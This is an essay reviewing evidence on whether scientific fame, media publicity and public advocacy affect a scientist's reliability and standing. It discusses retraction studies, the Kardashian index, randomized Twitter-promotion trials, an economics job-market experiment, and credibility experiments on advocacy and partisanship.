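Papers that journals later retract, or formally withdraw, for serious errors or evidence of misconduct tend to attract more attention than others from the start. Peng, Romero and Horvát (2022), in *Dynamics of cross-platform attention to retracted papers*, compared 2,830 retracted papers with 13,599 papers from the same journals, of similar age and by similarly cited authors. In the six months after publication, before any retraction, the retracted papers had more mentions on social media, in the news, on blogs and in reference works such as Wikipedia. On Twitter, the difference remained when Peng and colleagues left out tweets that criticized the paper.

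A typical retracted article gets only slightly more online attention than other articles. *Online Engagement with Retracted Articles* (2022) counted an average of 7.09 original tweets about each retracted article and 5.64 about each of the others. Serghiou, Marton and Ioannidis (2021), in *Media and social media attention to retracted articles according to Altmetric*, compared retracted articles with others from the same issue of the same journal. The retracted articles had the higher attention score in 253 of 450 groups and the lower score in only 57, but the median gap was half a point, on a scale where an article needs more than 20 points to count as popular. Some of this attention was due to the retraction. In the 47 groups where the researchers could exclude most of that attention, the retracted articles still scored higher in 23 and lower in 8, but the median gap fell to zero.

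Retractions are a poor measure of reliability because they include only the errors somebody noticed. Suppose 2 percent of well-known papers and 2 percent of obscure ones contain a fatal error, and readers find half of these errors in the well-known papers but only a tenth in the obscure ones. Journals would then retract 1 percent of the well-known papers and 0.2 percent of the obscure ones, a fivefold difference between two equally unreliable groups. Showing that the attention came before the retraction doesn't solve this problem, since attention would also come first if it led to scrutiny.

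Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* that journals retracted articles with heavy news or Twitter attention sooner than similar articles with none. Of the articles with heavy news coverage, 89 percent received at least some negative coverage, but the team measured this with software that looks for negative words and could mistake a grim subject for criticism.

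The reasons for retraction also differed. Mistakes accounted for 61 percent of the retractions among articles with heavy news coverage, compared with 32 percent among those with none. Falsification or manipulation accounted for 6.5 percent of the retractions among the heavily covered articles and 16.8 percent among those with no coverage. Journals tend to deal with mistakes faster than with fraud, so publicity may not be the only reason the heavily covered articles were retracted sooner.

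Colleagues probably hear more about errors in well-known work, which could lead them to overestimate how often prominent scientists are wrong. Memon, West and O'Connor (2025) found in *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* that a paper with 100 more citations before its retraction had about 20 more online mentions in the twelve months around it. Highly cited papers also lost more citations after retraction than papers with few citations.

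### The Kardashian index

Scientists even have an index of undeserved fame, though it began as a joke. In *The Kardashian index* (Hall, 2014), the genomics researcher Neil Hall worried that some scientists, like the television personality Kim Kardashian, were famous for being famous. He picked a "randomish" sample of 40 researchers on Twitter and fitted a curve to their followers and citations:

*F* = 43.3 × *C*^0.32

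Here *C* is a scientist's number of citations and *F* is the number of followers Hall would expect. The Kardashian index is the actual number of followers divided by *F*. Hall called anyone with an index above 5 a "Science Kardashian" and advised them to get off Twitter and write papers.

A biologist with 1,000 citations would be expected to have about 395 followers. If she has 4,000, her index is about 10, twice the limit. Publishing more papers would lower it slowly, because the exponent of 0.32 means that ten times as many citations only roughly double the expected following. To bring her index down to 5, she would need about 9,000 citations or half as many followers.

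The formula makes no sense for celebrities, because with so many followers the index measures almost nothing but fame. A scientist with 200,000 followers, about as many as one of the astrophysicists on Twitter had, would need nearly two billion citations to bring their index down to 5.

Hall's data don't support the Sagan effect either, since followers and citations rose together in his sample. A high index means a scientist has more followers than her citations predict, which could be because her research is weak or she explains things well. Hall used citations to represent scientific value, but Wu and colleagues found that a paper's citations were unrelated to its estimated replicability. Hall admitted that his analysis lacked rigour. His one serious point was that 11 of the 14 women had fewer followers than expected, which he thought might mean that scientists overlook women, that women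 promote themselves less, or both.

McClain and Neeley (2015), in *A critical evaluation of science outreach via social media*, called the index counterproductive and full of methodological problems, whether or not it was satire. They wanted researchers to study scientists with many followers as examples of success. McClain had a stake in the question, since he spent some 588 hours in 2013 on outreach through a popular marine science blog. But his objection is reasonable, because counting every surplus follower as a fault means assuming the Sagan effect instead of testing it.

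In 2022 John Ioannidis, one of Serghiou's co-authors, used the index for a serious analysis in BMJ Open. He compared prominent signatories of two rival statements on COVID-19, the Great Barrington Declaration, which opposed lockdowns, and the John Snow Memorandum, which opposed letting the virus spread among the young and healthy. He found highly cited scientists on both sides but much larger Twitter followings among the memorandum's signatories, which he suggested had made their position look more dominant among scientists than it was. Critics replied that he had treated a satire as a measurement. The index also doesn't measure whether those followers changed anyone's impression of scientific opinion. Some signatories may also have gained their followers by speaking about the pandemic, in which case their visibility was partly a result of the dispute.

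### Speaking outside one's field

A scientist can do excellent research and still be unreliable in public when she talks about subjects outside her expertise. Goodell's visible scientists were already irritating colleagues by doing this in the 1970s. The little evidence available suggests that most scientists stay fairly close to what they know. Yang and colleagues found that scientists on Twitter tended to post about papers in their own area of expertise, and the study of sixteen countries during the pandemic found that scientists commented outside their expertise only to a limited extent. But Yang and colleagues counted only posts that mentioned a research paper. Scientists who mostly read papers in their own field will mostly share those papers, even if they comment on other subjects in interviews.

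General eminence is a poor guide to expertise on a particular subject. *Characteristics of Top-Searched Individuals in Japan's Yen for Docs* lists the ten people the public searched for most often during the pandemic in a database of payments to doctors. Seven worked on infectious diseases, microbiology, epidemiology or respiratory medicine. A neurologist with no papers on the coronavirus had the highest h-index, 59, while the person with the most such papers, 34, had an h-index of 17. Searches in a payments database are only a rough sign of fame, and some people may have been looking for conflicts of interest.

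Climate change is a less reassuring case. *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists* ranked prominent climate contrarians and climate scientists separately by media visibility, then compared people at the same rank. The contrarians were consistently more visible, including in a selection of thirty mainstream outlets. This shows that media attention can go to people other than the leading researchers on a subject. It doesn't show how often scientists stray from their fields, because some of the contrarians aren't scientists.

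Colleagues may reasonably object when a scientist uses a reputation earned in one field to settle a question in another, because most listeners can't tell where the expertise ends. The objection is weaker when a question spans several fields, as nuclear winter did. It involved fires, smoke, weather and agriculture, and nobody was an expert on all of them. Scientists can also be wrong about subjects close to their own field. Sagan was wrong about the Kuwait oil fires, even though the movement of smoke through an atmosphere was close to his own research.

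Scientists who object to a colleague's public statements should criticize those statements, not her research. If an astronomer says foolish things about nutrition, her colleagues have reason to distrust her on nutrition, and perhaps to doubt her judgement in general. But they have hardly any reason to think less of her measurements of stars, because they can check those.

### When doubt would be a fair inference

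Someone who knows only that a psychology finding was in the news has some reason to trust it less than other findings from the same journal. If a scientist is famous for one startling result of her own, some doubt about her is also fair until someone has repeated it, because such results often fail to replicate. The evidence about surprising papers doesn't apply to a scientist known for explaining established research, as Sagan mostly did in *Cosmos*. Publication records matter too, because visible scientists tend to have better ones than their colleagues, and psychologists with better records had higher replication scores.

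To settle the question, researchers would have to sample scientists instead of papers. They could match scientists who became famous with others of the same field, rank and earlier record, then randomly choose papers from both groups from before and after the fame began. Independent teams could repeat the studies without knowing whose they were. If the famous scientists' papers were less reliable than their matches' even before the fame, it would mean that weaker researchers were more likely to become famous. If the difference appeared only afterwards, it would suggest that fame, or the work that comes with it, had made the research worse.

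Comparing the replication rates of visible scientists and their peers would be expensive, because it would take nearly 400 studies in each group to have a good chance of detecting a drop from 50 to 40 percent. By comparison, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences* (2025), the work of a very large collaboration, attempted to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers.

It would be easier to find out how well known the scientists who wrote those 164 papers were before they published them, or to do the same for the 14,126 papers that Wu and colleagues have already scored. The larger set would give a more precise but possibly biased answer. If the scores partly reflect style, popularizers might score low for the vivid prose that Diamond thought their colleagues resented.

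## Experiments that give researchers or papers more publicity

Researchers can't easily make scientists famous at random, but they can randomly choose papers or job candidates, publicize only those, and see how colleagues respond. This avoids the main problem with comparing popularizers to other scientists, which is that popularizers tend to have better records already. If researchers flip a coin for each of 200 papers to decide whether to publicize it, the two groups will probably start out about equal in quality, fashionableness and their authors' connections, and even in ways nobody has thought to measure. Any later difference must come from the publicity or from chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance would usually produce.

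In these experiments, the publicized papers or people have on the whole done about as well as the others or slightly better. They should have done worse if colleagues penalize visibility. But the publicity was modest, and much of it came from other academics.

### The New York Times strike

The best-known experiment of this kind happened by accident. In 1991 the sociologist David Phillips and three collaborators published a study of whether newspaper coverage led scientists to cite medical papers more. According to a press release from his university, UCSD (1991), they compared papers that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in 1979 and the *New York Times* covered with papers of the same category, in the same issues, that the newspaper did not cover. The covered papers received 73 percent more citations in the first year, and significantly more in each of the ten years after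 publication.

A strike at the *Times* in 1978 provided a way to test whether the papers it covered got extra citations simply because its reporters were good at spotting important papers. For twelve weeks, the newspaper printed only a reduced edition for the record and did not sell it to the public, but it went on selecting medical papers. If the reporters' judgement explained the extra citations, the papers they selected during the strike should have had them too. *Does publicity in the science press drive citations?* (Antonoyiannakis, 2021), which reviews this research, reports that they did not.

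The press release's claim that this result "disproves" the idea that the *Times* merely picked out noteworthy papers is too strong. Twelve weeks covers only about twelve issues of a weekly journal, so there can't have been many papers to compare, and a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed. Reporters may also have chosen papers differently for a reduced edition. Other news organizations often followed the *Times*, so the 73 percent may include the effect of their stories.

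Without a newspaper strike, it is very difficult to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of journalists choosing good papers. In *Correlations between the selection of topics by news media and scientific journals* (2023), Leidecker-Sandmann, Koppers and Lehmkuhl argued that serious journalists and scientific journals both look mainly for findings that are true, new and relevant. They identified 983 papers that had received heavy international news coverage and counted the papers on similar topics that journals published before and after the coverage. In 59 percent of cases, journals published more afterwards. Researchers may have been following the news, or reporters and researchers may both have been responding to the same events, such as the arrival of a new virus.

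This objection applies to Phillips's figures for 1979 but much less to those from the strike, when selection continued but publicity mostly stopped. The strike result is therefore still useful, despite its size.

*RESEARCH ON REPORTING*, a column for science writers published by NASW, concluded that scientists assume research covered in the *Times* is more important, even in their own specialties. If so, newspaper coverage improves a paper's reputation among colleagues, the reverse of the Sagan effect. A simpler explanation is that scientists noticed the paper because they had read about it in the newspaper. In either case, newspaper coverage did not deter them from citing it, though their opinion of its authors is unknown.

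Many physicists and astronomers post new papers on arXiv, a public server that sends out a daily list, and papers at the top of the list get more citations. Some authors time their submissions to reach the top, and they tend to do this with their best work. Other papers land there by accident, which creates an unplanned experiment. According to Antonoyiannakis, Dietrich found that such papers in astrophysics also gained citations, though not as many as papers whose authors had aimed for the top. Ginsparg and Haque found the same pattern in theoretical particle physics.

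Attention from colleagues may matter more for citations than attention from the public. Antonoyiannakis, who worked for the publisher of *Physical Review Letters*, analysed papers from that journal that various publications had highlighted. Papers with an expert commentary explaining their importance had about 44 extra citations after five years. Those with a news story written for non-physicists had about two extra, which is indistinguishable from none. This wasn't an experiment, because editors chose the papers, and they presumably gave expert commentaries to the more important ones. Still, there was no sign that explaining a paper to the public made physicists cite it less.

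### Papers tweeted by lot

Twitter made randomized trials easy to run, and several journals ran them. Jessica Luc and colleagues got the most impressive result. They took 112 papers from two thoracic surgery journals and promoted a randomly chosen half through the journals' social media network. According to Research2Reality, one member of the network tweeted about four papers a day and all the other members retweeted them. The thirteen accounts had about 53,000 followers in total. After a year, the tweeted papers had gained an average of 3.1 citations, compared with 0.7 for the others.

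*Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* describes a larger and longer trial. Trevor Branch and ten other scientists, all experienced science communicators, each took one life sciences journal. Between December 2018 and April 2020, Branch randomly picked ten sets of five new papers from each journal. The scientist assigned to the journal tweeted about one paper in each set, in their usual style, and did not tweet about the other four. That made 110 tweeted papers and 440 others.

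In the five journals with daily download figures, people downloaded the tweeted papers 3.9 times as often as the others on the day of the tweet. But three years later the tweeted papers had slightly more citations, 8.6 against 8.0 in one database and 13.4 against 12.0 in another, and either difference could easily be due to chance. Branch and colleagues estimated that detecting gains this small would have taken between 330 and 770 tweeted papers, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit. The eleven scientists had put years into Twitter and had good reason to hope for a better result, which makes this one more credible.

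Several differences between the trials could explain their conflicting results. Luc and colleagues had only 56 papers in each group, and the groups differed by about 134 citations in total, which a dozen unusually highly cited papers could account for. Researchers cite most papers rarely and a few very often, so random assignment can leave small groups unbalanced.

The audiences also differed. Followers of a surgical journal are presumably surgeons, some of whom write papers. Branch and colleagues note that accounts with more than 10,000 followers usually have about as many followers among the general public as among scientists, and the public doesn't write papers. Tweets from thirteen accounts may also have more effect than tweets from one. A researcher quoted by Chemistry World thought a paper might gain more citations if many people tweeted about it, although he still expected any effect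 to be relatively modest.

A larger or more suitable audience doesn't easily explain a fourfold difference. Each tweet in the life sciences trial drew about 18 clicks on the link to the paper. Suppose that the surgeons' network, with about three times as many followers as a typical account in that trial, drew three times as many clicks. To produce 2.4 extra citations, about one in 23 people who clicked would have had to write and publish a paper citing the article within a year. This is only a rough calculation, since people can find a paper later without clicking on the tweet, but it makes the surgical result look implausibly large.

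In *Intention to Tweet*, Phil Davis (2020), who writes about academic publishing, questioned the trial by Luc and colleagues. A week later, he reanalysed the results and found no citation benefit. Luc and colleagues replied that they stood by their data.

Other medical trials found much smaller effects, so the field of medicine doesn't seem to be the explanation either. *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing* and *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles* (known as #TweetTheJournal) found no significant difference in citations. Branch and colleagues also summarize earlier trials at journals of public health, cardiology and headache medicine.

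| Trial | Papers promoted / not promoted | Promotion | Citations, promoted v. not promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health | 65 / 65 | The journal's blog, Facebook and Twitter | 4.11 v. 3.65 after two years |
| Cardiology | About 347 / 347 | Twitter and a day of free access | 12 percent more |
| Thoracic surgery | 56 / 56 | Thirteen Twitter accounts | 3.1 v. 0.7 after one year |
| Headache medicine | 24 / 24 | Press releases, news and social media | 11 to 19 percent more after two years |
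| Life sciences | 110 / 440 | One scientist's tweet | 7 to 12 percent more after three years |
| Neurosurgery | 89 / 88 | One tweet from the journal | 5.35 v. 7.09 after two years |
| #TweetTheJournal | 80 / 82 | Twitter | Median of 1 in both groups after one year |

The cardiology result looked statistically significant at first, but the analysis assumed that citations vary less from paper to paper than they do. Davis argued that the result was no longer significant after allowing for the extra variation. The free access might also have produced some of the extra citations. In the headache trial, the gain was barely significant in two databases and not significant in a third.

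Most of these results are consistent with either a gain of about 10 percent in citations or no effect. The neurosurgery papers that were tweeted had about a quarter fewer citations than the others, but the counts varied so much that the true effect could be anything from a loss of nearly five citations per paper to a gain of about one. These experiments provide no good evidence that publicity makes colleagues cite a paper less.

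These trials are a weak test of the penalty claim, however, because the publicity was for papers and someone else arranged it. A surgeon who dislikes self-promotion has no reason to resent a colleague whose paper was tweeted by a journal. As with the TED speakers, colleagues may also keep citing people they think less of.

### Economists looking for jobs

*Social media promotion improves job market outcomes* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that publicized economists while other academics were deciding whether to hire them. The 519 participants, who were looking for jobs in the 2022–2023 season, each wrote a tweet about their main research paper, and the team posted all the tweets from one account. The team then randomly chose 247 of the tweets and asked 80 established economists with large Twitter followings to share them with a neutral comment. Software matched each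 candidate to an economist who worked on similar topics, and the team adjusted some matches by hand.

To help underrepresented groups, Qiu and colleagues gave women, ethnic minorities and LGBTQ+ candidates a two-thirds chance of promotion in the lottery and everyone else a one-third chance, and they allowed for this in the analysis. The established economists shared 88 percent of the tweets assigned to them, but the team counted everyone chosen for promotion as promoted, which keeps the comparison random.

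Candidates chosen for promotion got about 4,900 views each, compared with 900 for the others. They also did somewhat better in the job market:

| Outcome | Average without promotion | Extra with promotion | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 16.6 | 1.2 | −1.0 to 3.5 |
| Campus visits | 5.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 to 2.0 |
| Job offers | 3.0 | 0.4 | −0.05 to 0.9 |

Only the effect on campus visits, which usually follow a successful interview, was statistically significant. The effect on offers narrowly missed significance. For tenure-track jobs alone, which most of the candidates wanted, none of the three gains was significant. Qiu and colleagues think the promotion may have come too late to affect interviews, since employers had already sent out many invitations by the time it ended.

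Even the extra campus visits are uncertain, because a fifth of the candidates never reported their results and promoted candidates were slightly more likely to report. If the additional respondents mostly had good news, the promoted group would look more successful than it was. When the team allowed for the most extreme patterns of this kind, it could no longer rule out zero effect on interviews or visits. In both groups, about 92 percent of those who replied had found a job, and salary and satisfaction did not differ significantly.

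Women gained the most, receiving 0.9 more offers if they were promoted, on top of an average of three. The team suggests that publicity from someone else may help women more because they tend to promote their own work less than men do. This is plausible, but the result needs repeating. According to the trial's registration (Chen 2022, *Social Media Exposure and Job Outcomes*), the team planned the sample around underrepresented groups as a whole, not women separately, and those groups together did not benefit significantly more than other candidates.

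Critics called the experiment unethical because helping some candidates might hurt others competing for a limited number of jobs. The team replied that many employers fail to fill their posts, so better information could increase the total number of people hired. If promoted candidates took campus visits from unpromoted ones in the trial, the gap between the groups would exaggerate the benefit of promotion. The exaggeration was probably small, since the team had identified 2,714 candidates on the market and most of the competition was outside the trial.

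Promotion did not visibly backfire, which is the result that matters most for the Sagan effect. The confidence interval for job offers extends only to a loss of about one offer per twenty candidates, although missing replies make it less reliable than it looks. The economists whom the team asked to predict the results, including 31 it had recruited to share the tweets, didn't expect a backlash either. Their average forecast for interviews was even more optimistic than the actual result.

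A tweet from a senior economist in the same field is more like a letter of recommendation than like fame. Candidates matched with highly cited economists received 2.1 more campus visits than those matched with less cited ones, but candidates got more tenure-track visits when the economist had fewer followers. The matching wasn't random, so candidates with highly cited promoters may have been working on more fashionable topics. Still, the pattern suggests that employers cared more about who recommended a candidate than about how many people saw the tweet.

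Peter Rousseau, the secretary of the American Economic Association, noticed the same pattern. In a commentary reproduced in *Peter Rousseau comments on our field experiment involving the Econ job market* (2026), he also warned that recruiters can hold excessive self-promotion against a candidate. He offered no data on this, but he has long experience of the job market. Employers could welcome a candidate whom a respected professor has praised and also dislike one who posts about her own paper every day.

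### Much less than television

*Cosmos* reached about a hundred thousand times as many people as a promoted job candidate's tweet. If colleagues resent fame in proportion to the attention it brings, as Sagan thought, a tweet with a few thousand views might not cause any resentment. The *New York Times* reaches far more people than such a tweet, but a single article about a medical paper rarely makes its authors famous.

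The experiments also left out most of what popularizers do. Nobody had to give up research time to write a book, appear in a documentary or simplify their results for a magazine, and the thoracic surgeons did not become known for their personal style. So the trials can't test whether public work reduces a scientist's output, and they barely test whether colleagues object to a popular style.

An organization that trains or pays scientists to work with the public could run a better experiment. If it had 300 suitable applicants for 100 places, it could choose at random and follow all 300 for ten years, comparing their papers, grants and promotions. Those chosen would spend substantial time on public work, and their colleagues would know about it. However, few of them would become famous, and the results would apply only to scientists who wanted to do such work.

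### Rating the same scientist with and without outreach

To test directly whether scientists think less of peers who popularize, researchers would have to ask them to judge the same person with and without a public career. For example, chemists could each read the CV of an invented chemist applying for a professorship. Every CV would list the same publications, grants and teaching, but a random half would also say that she had presented a television series. All the chemists would then rate her research and say whether they would hire her. Since each would see only one version, few would guess that the experiment was about television.

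Comparing the television presenter only with a version of her that has the space left blank wouldn't show whether television itself lowered her ratings, because any large commitment outside research might do so. A third group could read that she spent the same time editing a journal, and a fourth that she spent it skydiving. If Sean Carroll was right that academics forgive hobbies that don't resemble academic work, the skydiver should get higher ratings than the television presenter.

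The experiment could also vary the quality of her publications, since excellent papers should overcome her peers' suspicion that she is a weak researcher, but not their envy. Other versions could replace the series with school visits, to separate the effect of fame from that of outreach in general.

Each reader should also guess how the other readers rated the scientist. If the average rating were the same for both versions but readers expected their colleagues to rate the presenter lower, that would be good evidence of pluralistic ignorance. Surveys that ask only about "other scientists" can't provide this evidence.

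To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, researchers would need around 250 scientists for each version, assuming the ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. The survey of German professors had enough respondents to test sixteen versions with groups of that size.

Scientists may be more generous to an imaginary chemist than to a real competitor, so a funding agency could run a similar experiment with real applications. It would remove mentions of public work from the copies sent to a random half of the reviewers and compare the scores. The agency would have to exclude reviewers who already knew the applicant from television, which would weaken the test because they are the most likely to be tired of her.

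## Whether advocacy costs more than explanation

The publicity tested in the experiments promoted research, but no scientist in them told the public what to do about that research. Scientists who urge a policy may get a worse reception than those who only explain. Sagan may have made more enemies through his nuclear winter campaign than through *Cosmos*.

A voter who distrusts a climate scientist because of her advocacy can ignore her, but a colleague can reject her grant application and an employer can fire her. Nearly all the experiments test the public's reaction. They measure credibility, which usually means how competent, honest and well-meaning people think a scientist is.

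### Policy recommendations

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University in Virginia tested reactions to a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson. Participants read his biography and a single Facebook post in which he promoted an interview about his work, one of the team wrote in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* The sample was 1,235 Americans, according to The Scientist's *The Science of Science Advocacy*.

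The team randomly assigned each participant one of six versions of the post. At one extreme, Wilson reported that atmospheric carbon dioxide had recently passed 400 parts per million. In other versions, he discussed the risks and benefits of several policies, or called for action without specifying any. At the other extreme, he recommended a particular policy, either limiting emissions from coal-fired power stations or building more nuclear power stations.

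Only the nuclear recommendation lowered Wilson's credibility, and Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* describes the loss as slight. Recommending limits on coal did not noticeably harm his credibility, and participants did not think less of scientists in general. The team suspected that people were reacting to nuclear power rather than to advocacy itself.

Each version had only about 200 readers, which gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations. A smaller loss could easily have gone unnoticed. The post was also very mild, since participants never saw the interview itself. In a commentary quoted in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), the climate scientist Simon Donner warned colleagues not to treat the result as "a green light" to say anything they liked.

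Kotcher also worked on a larger experiment that varied how controversial the recommendation was. Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *Controversy matters*, gave 2,453 American adults a *USA Today* opinion piece by Dr Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. Some participants read only about the dangers. Others read the same text plus a call for legislation, either to warn the public or to regulate and mandate a solution. For flu, the mild proposal was to put up handwashing signs in restaurants and public buildings, and the controversial one was to require every American to get a yearly flu shot.

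The table gives the change in Wilson's credibility, on an eight-point scale, compared with the version that only described the dangers. The figures come from *Correction* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2019), which fixed errors in the original data. An asterisk marks a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Topic | Law to warn people | Law to regulate or mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | +0.22 | −0.38* |
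| Marijuana | −0.05 | −0.17 |
| Severe weather | +0.28* | +0.26* |
| Climate change | +0.30* | −0.01 |

Only the proposal for compulsory flu shots clearly hurt Wilson, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Participants rated it the most controversial of the eight proposals. They rated the climate mandate almost as controversial, but it had no effect, so a scientist can't predict the reaction from controversy alone.

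When Wilson recommended a law, participants noticed that he was trying to persuade them but didn't hold it against him. Scientists who avoid advocacy often fear that the public distrusts anyone who tries to persuade it, but among participants who read about flu, those who thought Wilson wanted to persuade people rated him slightly *higher*, other perceived motives being equal. Recommending compulsory flu shots seems to have hurt him because it made participants doubt that he wanted to inform or serve the public. Participants may instead have disliked the proposal, thought less of Wilson for it and only then assumed worse motives.

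Scientists can gain credibility by recommending something that few people object to. Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, gave 996 Dutch adults a text about the climate benefits of replacing garden tiles with plants. In one version a professor stuck to the facts, and in the other he told everyone to remove their tiles. Readers found him slightly more credible when he advocated, mainly because he seemed more sensitive and more concerned about society, but they did not feel more called to act. The advocacy version also mentioned that he had removed the tiles from his own garden, so readers may have liked the personal touch more than the advocacy.

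Most people also say in surveys that they approve of scientists getting involved in policy. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, questioned 71,922 people and found that, in most countries, most people trusted scientists and wanted them to engage more in society and policymaking. Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, put worldwide support for scientists' advocacy at 54 percent, with 20 percent opposed. They also cited an American survey in which 67 percent of Democrats but only 35 percent of Republicans thought scientists should take an active role in policy debates. People who approve of advocacy in general may still object when a scientist advocates something they dislike.

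### Party politics

Scientists who show which political party they favour lose more credibility than Dr Wilson did. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, first used language models to classify the tweets of 97,737 American academics from 2016 to 2022. They found that 44 percent of the academics had taken a side at least once on abortion, climate action, immigration, income redistribution or racial equality, compared with 7 percent of American Twitter users.

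They then showed 1,704 Americans profiles of five invented scientists. Each profile listed the scientist's sex, field, rank and university, followed by a Twitter biography and a real tweet that suggested strong or moderate support for one of the two main parties, or for neither. Participants rated each scientist's credibility from 0 to 10. The table shows how the ratings differed from those of the neutral scientist.

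| Scientist | All participants | Democratic participants | Republican participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Democrat | −11% | About the same | −26% |
| Moderate Democrat | −7% | About the same | −16% |
| Moderate Republican | −9% | −18% | +3% |
| Strong Republican | −39% | −60% | −12% |

Participants were also less willing to read an opinion piece by a partisan scientist. The drop ranged from 4.5 percent for the moderate Democrat to 42 percent for the strong Republican. Results were similar in a second sample of 2,000 people.

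Strongly partisan scientists lost more credibility than moderately partisan ones in both parties, and the strong Republican lost far more than the strong Democrat. But each level of partisanship had its own biography and tweet, and people may have found the strongly Republican tweet more objectionable for reasons besides party. The result therefore doesn't necessarily show that Americans punish Republican scientists more for the same behaviour. In a smaller experiment, 135 journalists, about 62 percent of them liberal, saw only the biographies. They rated the strong Republican 33 percent less credible than the neutral scientist. They rated the strong Democrat 5 percent less credible, which could be chance.

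### Why mild recommendations and partisan posts have different effects

Dr Wilson never mentioned a party, and Kotcher's participants rated all his statements as more scientific than political. A climate scientist who recommends limits on coal tells readers his opinion on a subject close to his research. If he also shows that he is a loyal Democrat, they learn that he might have held that opinion whatever the research found. Even fair-minded readers then have some reason to discount what he says, and opponents have a reason to dislike him.

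The experiments also compared advocates with different kinds of neutral scientist. Even Kotcher's neutral version of Wilson talked about climate change, which divides Americans by party. Conservatives found him less credible than other participants did, whether or not he recommended anything. He may therefore have lost credibility with some of them for being a climate scientist, before the experiment could measure any effect of advocacy.

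In a further experiment, Alabrese and colleagues measured how the subject of an economist's tweets affected his credibility. Some participants saw an economist who tweeted about economic theory, and others saw one who tweeted about research on how certain policies harmed migrants' health. Neither declared a political affiliation. Democrats found the second economist 8.6 percent more credible than the first, while Republicans found him 12 percent less credible. Adding "advocate for equality" to his biography lowered his credibility among Republicans by only another 5 percent. So a scientist can lose more credibility with some people by explaining politically unwelcome research than by adding a political slogan to his biography.

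These opposite reactions can cancel out in an average. Suppose half of Wilson's readers like a proposal and rate his credibility 0.4 points higher, while the other half dislike it and rate him 0.4 points lower. The average doesn't change, even though he has lost a good deal of credibility with half his readers. Readers split slightly in this way even over Dutch garden tiles. Those who were worried about climate change tended to prefer the professor who advocated, and those who were less worried tended to prefer the one who stuck to the facts.

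Finally, Alabrese and colleagues had each participant rate five scientists in a row, which made the contrast between them obvious. Kotcher's participants saw only one version of Wilson and couldn't compare him with a more restrained colleague. People sometimes compare scientists directly, as when two appear in the same television debate, but more often they come across a single post. Having participants rate several scientists probably exaggerates the everyday effect, while showing them only one can miss small effects unless the sample is large. This difference in method can't fully explain the different results, though, because the economist experiment showed each participant only one economist and still found clear differences.

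### Marches and arrests

Some scientists protest for a policy as well as recommending it. Thürmer and colleagues call this kind of direct public action activism, and distinguish it from advocacy through ordinary channels. They ran one of the few experiments that directly compare campaigning with explaining. In 2024 they showed 491 Americans two environmental scientists who did similar research. One frequently shared findings with the media and in public lectures, while the other attended rallies, wrote to politicians and belonged to activist groups.

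Participants thought the activist slightly less competent and more hypocritical, but no less persuasive. The difference in competence was about 0.15 standard deviations. If there had been no ties, about 56 percent of participants would have rated the activist less competent than the other scientist, and 44 percent more competent. Kotcher's experiment was too small to reliably detect an effect of this size, so the two results don't conflict.

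The activist's statement may have made attending rallies seem more damaging to a scientist's standing than it is. In it, she said that her research was closely aligned with her politics and that she saw no strong divide between her research and her activism. Many readers would take that as an admission of bias. A scientist who marched at weekends and said nothing about her politics influencing her research might have lost less standing.

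A second experiment, with 636 people in 2025, compared a scientist who engaged in civil disobedience (deliberate, peaceful lawbreaking) with one who only did research and teaching. Participants again saw the activist as less competent and more hypocritical, and they also trusted her field less. But unlike her colleague, she was also publicly visible, so the experiment can't show how much of the loss was due to activism alone.

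*Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,856 Americans read about a climate protest that an environmental scientist either endorsed or joined. The protest was either a legal march or an act of civil disobedience. Participants found the scientist as credible when he joined the protest as when he only endorsed it. Thürmer and colleagues point out that no version had a scientist who neither endorsed nor joined the protest. The result therefore shows that joining a protest reduces a scientist's credibility little more than endorsing one does, but both might reduce it compared with saying nothing.

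The psychologist Ronald Friedman also found no damage when students read about a scientist who took part in climate protests (Reynolds 2024, *Does climate activism undermine scientific credibility?*). But Thürmer and colleagues say the students leaned left and strongly supported environmental action. They also mention a survey taken before and after the March for Science, a set of American rallies in April 2017. Liberals' attitudes to scientists became more positive and conservatives' more negative, which is consistent with the experiments with partisan tweets.

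### What scientists think of colleagues who campaign

In a global survey described by Dablander and colleagues, more scientists agreed than disagreed that scientists should do more advocacy and protest. About a quarter said they had protested, and almost half said they were willing to engage in civil disobedience. Van Sebille and colleagues report that 29 percent of respondents to the same survey had engaged in advocacy and 58 percent were willing to.

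These figures may overstate the support, because scientists who care about climate activism are probably more likely to answer questions about it. In another survey, climate scientists in several countries generally saw little conflict between science and activism. But about half of them belonged to groups such as Greenpeace or Extinction Rebellion, and Thürmer and colleagues note that these members saw the least conflict. They also cite research in which around 10 percent of scientists worried that protesting might conflict with their professional role, for instance by making them seem less objective.

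Fear of colleagues' disapproval seems to keep some scientists from advocacy. Van Sebille and colleagues list reprimands from peers and institutions, and loss of public credibility, among the consequences that deter scientists. Lack of time, lack of skill and the belief that advocacy isn't a researcher's job also deter them. Kotcher, who had spent four years as a communications officer at the National Academy of Sciences, told Eos that scientific institutions put "a lot of normative pressure" on scientists to avoid anything resembling advocacy.

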